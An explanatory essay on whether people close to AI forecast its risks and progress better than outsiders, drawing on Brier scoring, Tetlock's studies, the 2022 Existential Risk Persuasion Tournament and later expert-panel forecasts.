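# Does Being Close to AI Make People Better Judges of Its Risks?

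## Kinds of closeness and how a judgement of risk is scored

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, to disasters that could kill millions of people, with threats to jobs, fraud and cyberattacks in between. Well-informed people disagree widely about how likely the worst of these are, and part of the disagreement is over who is in a position to judge. Many of those who build AI, use it all day or work beside it believe that they see its dangers more clearly than outsiders do. Critics reply that insiders have a stake in the answer and grow used to things that ought to worry them. Psychologists have long studied an older version of this dispute, whether experts predict events in their own field better than informed outsiders do. They ask people for numerical forecasts and later compare these with what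 happened. The best known of these psychologists, Philip Tetlock, ran one such study for almost twenty years.

### Four ways of being close

Closeness means regular first-hand contact with AI, which people get in at least four ways. Builders design, train and test the systems. Heavy users rely on them for hours a day. Other people work for employers that have brought in AI, often without the workers having asked for it. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject under discussion, in a field that AI is entering. For example, a virologist is a domain expert when the question is whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus.

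A schoolteacher who spends every evening reading homework that pupils wrote with a chatbot probably knows better than any engineer, after a term, what the chatbot does to a fifteen-year-old's ability to build an argument. But the teacher may never have used the chatbot and doesn't know what its developer will release next year. An engineer at the developer may know a good deal about next year's release and nothing about fifteen-year-olds. Both can truthfully say they are close to AI, so the claim that people close to AI judge its risks better means little unless we know what they are close to.

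### What people judge

The word "risk" also covers at least five different judgements, which vary widely in how far anyone can check them.

| What people judge | An example | Can anyone score it today? |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does now | "This tool finds most of the errors in my code." | Yes, with a test or a trial |
| What AI will soon be able to do | "A model will pass this exam by the end of next year." | Yes, once the date has passed |
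| What effect AI will have in practice | "Hospitals that adopt it will make fewer mistakes." | In part: it takes time, and a comparison with hospitals that did not adopt it |
| How AI affects one's own work | "It saves me an hour a day." | In part: only if someone also measures the work |
| How likely a rare disaster is | "There is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century." | No |

People easily confuse one row with the next, especially what AI can do with what it will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked, therefore separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation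 of labour. An engineer who watches a model pass a hard test learns something about the first date but little about the second.

Even judgements in the top row can be scored wrongly. Researchers usually measure what AI does now with benchmarks, which are fixed tests for AI models. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Test questions also leak into the models' training text. A user who finds a tool worse than its scores suggest may therefore be right.

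### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurately someone forecast whether an event would happen. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared), and someone who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.49 (0.7 squared). Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

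Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a person believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%. Tetlock (2015), in the recorded seminar *Edge Master Class 2015*, said he used the rule in his tournaments because forecasters who inflate a number out of vanity or emotion lose accuracy points.

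One event is very little evidence of how good a forecaster is, though. The person who said 30% may have been reasonable, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. With many questions, we can also measure calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

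A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.21, but tells people nothing useful. Suppose another forecaster says 60% on half of the days and 0% on the rest, and it rains on six in ten of the 60% days and none of the 0% days. The calibration is just as good, and the average score falls to 0.12. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book about his long study, Jason Collins calls this extra quality discrimination, which means giving high numbers to what happens and low numbers to what does not. The constant 30% is a base rate, the frequency of something across all comparable cases, and anyone can look it up. If closeness is worth anything for forecasting, it should let people improve on the base rate.

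A fair comparison also requires everyone to answer the same questions at about the same time. Otherwise, people who choose easy questions, or answer late, when the news has partly settled the outcome, will look like better judges than they are.

This kind of scoring works badly for rare disasters because very different forecasts can get similar scores. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.000001. The difference is about a quarter of the 0.04 penalty for saying 80% about something that does happen, yet the two forecasts call for entirely different policies. Checking the calibration of people who say 1% would take hundreds of such forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers can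 also ask for near-term forecasts, as the organisers did in the 2022 tournament that compared AI and other experts with superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Using those to judge the long-term forecasts assumes that skill on questions about next year carries over to questions about the end of the century.

### Why closeness might help, and why it might not

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock place weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professions studied. They credit the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them when clear feedback arrives the next day. A heavy user of AI can get similar feedback by guessing whether the model will manage a task and finding out within a minute. People who build AI get this feedback too, and they also have private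 information. Sarma and colleagues consider the leading laboratories best placed to measure how far AI already speeds up AI research, and expect outsiders who work from indirect signals to be far less reliable.

People get quick feedback only on things that happen often. Suppose one session in a thousand with some AI tool goes badly wrong. After a hundred sessions, about nine users in ten will have seen no such failure, and each uneventful session will have made the tool feel a little safer. This is habituation, which is hard for them to tell from learning. The tenth user, who has seen one failure in a hundred sessions, will overestimate the risk about tenfold if they go by experience alone. Someone who has never used the tool but knows the incident statistics would judge the risk better than either.

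Insiders tend to neglect such statistics because they forecast from more vivid knowledge of their own project, its people and its plan. Collins describes the same fault in Tetlock's political experts, who nearly always estimated probabilities by assuming that their own view of the world was correct.

Another kind of closeness is an interest in the outcome, most obviously a salary or shares. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Loyalty can have the same effect as money. Tetlock told his seminar about a question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as an accusation that Israel had killed him, and said no. The best forecasters gave higher probabilities because they had thought of several other ways the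 polonium could have got there, and the investigators did find evidence of it. At the same seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults. This gives analysts a career motive to overstate their certainty, which the Brier score removes but ordinary working life does not.

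The last reason for caution is the selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks observed differ from those left out. People who found a chatbot useless stopped using it, so a survey of heavy users misses them. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may find it easier to take a job building it, but others take such jobs because they fear AI and want to influence how it turns out. So when people close to AI disagree with people distant from it, they may have disagreed before the first group became close. Closeness does not produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

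### The certainty trough

All of this assumes that closeness pushes judgement steadily one way or the other. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. He proposed a different pattern, which goes back to his work on the guidance of nuclear missiles. In this pattern, the makers of a technology know its weak points and are fairly unsure of it. People one step back, who use it or are committed to it but did not make it, are the most certain. Doubt rises again among people who are far away or who favour a rival. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

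If the pattern holds for AI, the most confident people in the business would be in sales or the customer's management, and the research staff would be more hesitant.

Myanna Lahsen, in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), tested the idea on the scientists who build general circulation models, the large computer programs that project climate change. She drew on interviews and time spent among the modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it hard to tell producers from users, because many people do some of both and several groups contribute to one model. She also rejected an assumption she saw in the trough, that producers are the best judges of how accurate their products are. Some users saw shortcomings that the modellers missed.

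*Truth Machines* (2006), a Climate Audit post by a blogger critical of climate modelling, quotes one of Lahsen's sharper passages. Meteorologists at an American research centre, who wanted a chance to check the models, complained to her of a "fortress mentality". One said the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". The climate modeller Isaac Held objected in the comments that, although some modellers oversell their work and others are too critical of it, most spend the bulk of their time comparing the models with observations and studying where they differ.

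Lahsen's case seems to show a conflict between two kinds of closeness more than it refutes the value of closeness. Her modellers were close to the program, and her meteorologists were close to the weather. The teacher and the engineer differ in the same way. But neither Lahsen nor MacKenzie scored anyone's forecasts, so their work describes how certain people were, not how accurate, and a researcher who is much less certain than a salesman can still be overconfident.

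### Tetlock's political experts

The largest body of scored expert judgement from before the AI boom is about politics. Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some kind of forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, the typical expert had a doctorate and twelve years in the field. A question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose strength, hold its position or gain strength, or economic growth could fall below, within or above a certain band. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions to compare with what happened.

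The experts did only slightly better than a rule that gives each outcome one chance in three, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did worse than simple formulas that extend the recent past, and much worse than proper statistical models. Years of experience and answering within their own specialty made no difference to their accuracy, although specialists were more confident in their own field.

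These results have fed more contempt for experts than they can support. Collins points out that Berkeley students, who stood in for the uninformed, did terribly, so knowledge did help. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the format made the chimpanzee look better than it should have, because the questions were hard, the answers came ready-made, and nobody had the option of predicting something absurd. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) later conceded in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study was not designed to bring out anyone's best. Wary professionals had agreed to take part only if they stayed anonymous, so there were no public winners or losers, and many probably answered without much thought.

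In the main comparison behind the finding about specialties, the "dilettantes" were people with doctorates working outside their exact area, not the clever amateurs many people remember. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points this out after going back to the book (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two are forum user names, the third a research consultancy). The book's study therefore found no gap between people very close to a subject and people fairly close to it, but a wide gap between both groups and the undergraduates. Gardner and Tetlock described the same pattern in Cato Unbound as diminishing returns to knowledge. They judged that in politics and economics the returns flatten out at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

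Better experts did differ from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for experts who explained everything with one big idea and "foxes" for those who drew on many small ones and doubted themselves more. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. Tetlock also found that experts with a strong need for firm answers, who were the most like hedgehogs, exaggerated how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own field. That may be the book's most uncomfortable result for the argument about AI, since AI experts offer the public the same kind of forecast.

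The study is still about politics, where feedback is slow and unclear. Weather forecasters get faster, clearer feedback. AI is somewhere in between, with fast feedback on what a model can do and very little on how it will affect a country.

### Analysts with secret data

Private information is insiders' strongest advantage, but one comparison seemed to show that it was worth nothing. From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament between teams of academics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won it with volunteers. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. They kept their lead the following year, when it would have shrunk if it had been due to luck alone. Tetlock remarked that software engineers were overrepresented among them and political scientists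 were scarce.

Over the same years, the intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a price of 60 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 60%. This one used points instead of money. It drew some 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

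In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The claim spread widely and became the standard proof that gifted generalists beat insiders.

The data behind that claim are weaker than it suggests. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, have since described the available data. Over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method, which pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market. There are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and there was no superforecasters' market that year to compare with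 the analysts' market. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out, so he must have relied on something else or on very early results.

How forecasts are combined matters as much as who makes them. The winning formula gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from better statistics of this kind at 35% over plain averaging, and the gain from recruiting better forecasters at about 10%. The analysts had no such formula, only a market with rather thin trading. A like-for-like comparison found that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

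A tie still suggests that access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage, at least on questions of this type. But it is a poor test of expertise, because nobody knows whether the analysts were trading on questions in their own fields. One commenter on the review imagined a specialist in the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

In another comparison, Samotin and colleagues report that the analysts' classified market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary written reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted that a study with this result had settled the matter. In that study, five analysts who had no part in the reports wrote down their own forecasts, then estimated the probabilities the reports implied. The accuracy of each analyst's estimates tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts almost perfectly, so a report's score may depend on how good a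 forecaster its reader was.

technicalities and colleagues could find only one study that set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts on equal terms. It was unpublished, and the forecasters came out about 3% ahead. They suspected, with 40% confidence, that knowledge would pay better in a technical field such as machine learning than it had in politics, since a forecaster has to understand a trend in AI before extending it.

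## The 2022 tournament that set AI and other experts against superforecasters

A tournament soon tested the guess that knowledge would help forecasters more in a technical field. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock, put the same questions about the future to superforecasters and to experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. It called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to the survival of humanity, and the name includes "persuasion" because participants could win prizes for good written arguments.

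### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some posts from 2023 swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them. Two analysts looked at each applicant's publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Closeness here therefore means professional knowledge of a subject, so a professor who writes about AI could qualify as easily as an engineer who trains it.

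Participants forecast outcomes for dates from 2024 to the end of the century. They refined their forecasts over four stages, in teams that wrote up the arguments on each side. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Few people outside the field regularly used a capable language model then, so the AI experts had a larger advantage over the generalists than they would today.

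Paying people for accuracy is simple when the answer will arrive in two or three years. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those with the closest predictions scored highest. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can mark for decades, although it directly measures how well they know other people's opinions.

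By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

### The AI questions

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to four results that later occurred. Three were scores that AI models reached on benchmarks, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

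| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to professional level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad question is the easiest of these to score because its outcome is yes or no. The experts' 8.6% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.835 (0.914 squared), and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.955 (0.977 squared). Lower is better, and a flat 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups gave the medal such a low chance that a planner relying on either forecast in 2022 would not have prepared for it.

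The 0.12 gap between the scores understates how much the two groups disagreed, because Brier scores bunch together at very low probabilities. The experts thought the medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1 after the medal, or 79% to 21%.

Doing the same for the other three questions and multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the four results were not independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people had expected, and whether a forecaster anticipated this determined how well they did on all four questions. If the four results amount to a single test, the fair figure is closer to their typical ratio, about 3 to 1, which is a weak reason to lean towards the experts on the speed of AI progress.

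These numbers may also come from very few experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute in 2023, reports that five AI experts answered one question about when advanced AI will arrive and nine answered another, compared with roughly 30 superforecasters on each. If the benchmark questions had similarly few experts, two or three well-informed people could account for most of the lead.

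### A tie across all subjects

The lead disappears over all 38 questions, on which experts answering within their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was small enough to be due to chance.

The experts could lead on AI and still tie overall because few of the questions were about AI. For example, using invented figures, experts who led by 0.85 standard deviations on four AI questions would tie overall if they trailed by 0.1 on each of the other 34. In at least one field, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight out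 of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the generalists did. This made them more accurate on AI, which moved fast, and less accurate on climate technology, which moved slowly. Perhaps people who work in a field tend to believe that it is about to take off, and in 2022 this happened to be true of AI. If so, closeness gave the AI experts a helpful bias and not much insight. But two climate questions are even weaker evidence than four AI ones, and the AI experts may have known something that the climate experts did not.

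Both groups did far better than educated members of the public on the same kind of question. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Tetlock's Berkeley students had similarly done worse than his experts.

Individual experts and superforecasters nevertheless failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall record depends heavily on the mix of subjects.

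Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

### An earlier contest, on AI benchmarks alone

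An expert's reasoning can help distinguish insight from a lucky bias, and one AI researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, published his. Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had created MATH, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. Models have long since outgrown the contest's best-known benchmarks, but it covered the same two tests as the tournament over nearly the same period.

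Steinhardt hired forecasters through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions, and asked them to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% on MATH in June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts for the following years surprisingly bold, and he came to believe that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. The forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attacks and was the only one of the four to measure a safety property.

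In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts after an hour's exercise with his research group. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared them with the scores of June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. He ranked Metaculus, a public forecasting website, level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind's forecasters. Because the tournament had asked about 2024 and not 2023, he judged its participants partly by how far their forecasts were from the latest ones on Metaculus. The results published in 2025 also put the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters.

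In a single year, people close to AI went from forecasting worse than the crowd to forecasting better than most of it. Steinhardt offers two explanations. Experts who register a forecast may be more likely to be right. Also, the poor expert forecasts he had in mind from 2021 were hallway remarks, while those from 2022 were written probabilities with a little money at stake. If the second explanation is right, much of what AI researchers say casually about the future deserves less weight than what they would write down in a contest.

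His reasoning from 2022 supports the case for insight. For MATH, he had listed changes that might raise the score and how many points each might add, and he found a total gain of about 14 points easy to imagine. By his count, the actual gain was 18. He had named several of the right causes, such as larger and better-trained models. By his estimate, the biggest gain came from training a model on step-by-step solutions, whereas he had mostly considered better ways to prompt a finished model to reason in steps. He had also forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data. Someone who only expected fast progress could not have produced such a list. However, he graded his own work, and on only two benchmarks.

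Part of the AI experts' advantage may have been that they heard the news sooner. In July 2022, just as the tournament's first forecasts were due, a model called Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt thinks they may have known about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages, once they had heard about it. An advantage of this kind lasts only weeks, until generalists read the same paper.

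Inside information may not show up in such contests at all. One person who took part in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question, among others, because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. In a discussion of whether insiders should bet on what they know, another reader pointed out that employees and early testers have a duty to keep such results secret. The people closest to AI are thus the most likely to be missing from the data, so these contests probably understate what insiders know about the next year or so.

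### What each group thought about extinction

The tournament's best-known numbers concern disasters. For AI, the organisers defined extinction as AI causing humanity to die out or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people, and catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Secondary sources give varying figures, partly because the tournament also asked about extinction and catastrophe from all causes together. The medians in the original report, for events by 2100, are these:

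| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows are the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered, and those in the last two are specialists in all the fields. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, the experts' estimate was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200.

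These medians depend on which participants are counted. In another post, Hadshar gives them for only the participants who also filled in a survey after the tournament, and the experts' 3% becomes 2% while the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.225%. The wording of the question may matter even more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), readers discussed a survey in which the institute had asked the public about extinction in two ways. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts, because most already had considered views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities, but neither group had been tested.

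The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Experts were also difficult to recruit, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter who pointed out the dropout rates suspected that a specialist willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world is more open than most to the idea that it might happen. If so, the 3% partly reflects who signed up and is weaker evidence of how working on AI affects a person's judgement.

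Participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters also scored better than the experts, but their lead came from predicting one another, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know what their friends think.

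Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. The survey asked participants to suppose that AI able to substitute fully for human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Even then, the experts' figure was six times as high. The rest of the dispute was about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it. Superforecasters who doubted extinction pointed, for example, to how hard it would be to kill millions of people in remote places. Their opponents replied that AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once.

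Still, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. They did the same with 100 extra researchers. The superforecasters were less worried, but they also thought efforts to prevent AI disasters were underfunded.

### Why accuracy on the near term did not settle the long term

The organisers had hoped the resolved questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the estimate of each long-term risk was close to zero and not statistically significant.

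This does not prove that accurate and inaccurate forecasters are equally good at forecasting to the end of the century. Most participants were so close in accuracy that luck on a few questions decided much of the ranking, which would hide a modest link if one existed. Many of the 38 questions, such as the price of hydrogen, also had nothing to do with AI, so forecasts on them are poor evidence of how well someone understands it.

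A deeper obstacle is that the two camps hardly disagreed about the near future. The original report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If a worried person and an unworried one expect roughly the same from the next three years, nothing that happens in those years can show which of them is right about 2100. The four AI results do separate the experts from the superforecasters a little, but only on the speed of progress, and the survey showed that agreeing on speed would have left most of the gap in their risk estimates.

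*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports the same split within the worried camp, whose members made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. The paper suggests that people seek evidence confirming their views more freely when they run little risk of being shown wrong. That would also explain why four months of paid argument moved neither side much. Some participants instead blamed the format, recalling comment threads among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames where a reply could take more than a week. One said that by the time a reply came, he had forgotten his own reasoning.

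Sarma and colleagues likewise take the stalemate as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events. The tournament cannot show whether it does, because its questions about the far future have not been resolved yet.

The next batch of questions comes due in 2030, and the groups differ on some of them. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered this question, put it at 9%. If he does affirm it, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he does not, both scores will be below 0.01.

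## Forecasts of AI progress from 2024 to 2026, compared by group

Forecasters have answered many shorter-term questions about AI since the 2022 tournament. Enough of these now have known answers to compare five groups: AI researchers, a mixed panel of experts, superforecasters, members of the public and the heads of AI companies. The comparison is rougher than the tournament's because the groups mostly answered different questions at different times. Closeness here usually means building AI or studying it for a living.

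### The researchers who said 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked, among other things, when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, 29 years away. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares this forecast with what happened. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

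According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the research group behind the survey wrote individually to about 20,000 authors in the 2023 round, offered them payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that the invitation would not appeal mainly to people who worry about AI. About 15% took part, and they answered nearly every question they saw. The 2054 figure is therefore hard to dismiss as the view of an unusual minority. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, in which case the profession as a whole expected a date even later than 2054.

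A better explanation is that respondents gave each question little thought. The survey takes about 15 minutes, respondents aren't paid for accuracy, and its organiser advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. AI research is also a broad field, so someone who has published on image recognition may know little more than an attentive outsider about how language models do mathematics.

In the 2023 round, the median researcher put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 5% or more. Researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts uses this as evidence that worried respondents did not inflate the result, but the similar medians also suggest that thinking about the subject for longer did not greatly change the typical researcher's estimate.

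### A panel with four kinds of expert

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts about AI roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the second round drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The experts took more care than the respondents to the researcher survey. The founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and that panellists wrote out their reasons.

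One question in that round asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert said 60%. This implies a much earlier date than the 2054 forecast by the researchers of December 2024, but the two answers are not strictly comparable, because the panel's question counted substantial help too. The panel also answered a month after AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the researchers could not have known about.

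Sarma and colleagues use this question to show how far experts disagree. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The most confident quarter get Brier scores of 0.04 or better against the solution that OpenAI published, the median expert gets 0.16, and the least confident quarter get 0.49 or worse. Even these scores overstate the panel's accuracy, because the question allowed fifteen years and the solution came after one. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86.

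The organisers also found almost no differences between the four kinds of expert. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups on single questions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The forecasts did not show economists to be especially sceptical or people in industry to be especially enthusiastic.

The comparison shows that profession mattered little to forecasts among people who were all following AI fairly closely. It is much weaker evidence about whether working at a leading AI company shapes forecasts, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members at launch worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few for their views to stand out in the group's average. The economists were probably unusual too, since an economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month for three years must already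 find the subject interesting.

Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the early forecasts about progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. The public differed from the experts more often, expecting less progress in 71% of cases. For example, the median expert forecast that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

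### Coding and mathematics scores

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

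Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. This figure and the 33% can both be right, because the benchmark's questions change over time. The 33% is the model's score on the 15 hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, of which it solved five. Solving eight out of 15 would give 53%, so Todd's figure probably also refers to hard problems, but from a different quarter. With so few problems, each one changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

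According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems when the panel answered. The median expert's forecast of 14% therefore meant that the best model's total would rise from one problem to two in the following year. It rose to five almost at once. The commenter thought this was a smaller jump than it seemed, because the models had already solved three different problems between them. Even so, the best model had passed the median forecast for 2026 before that year began.

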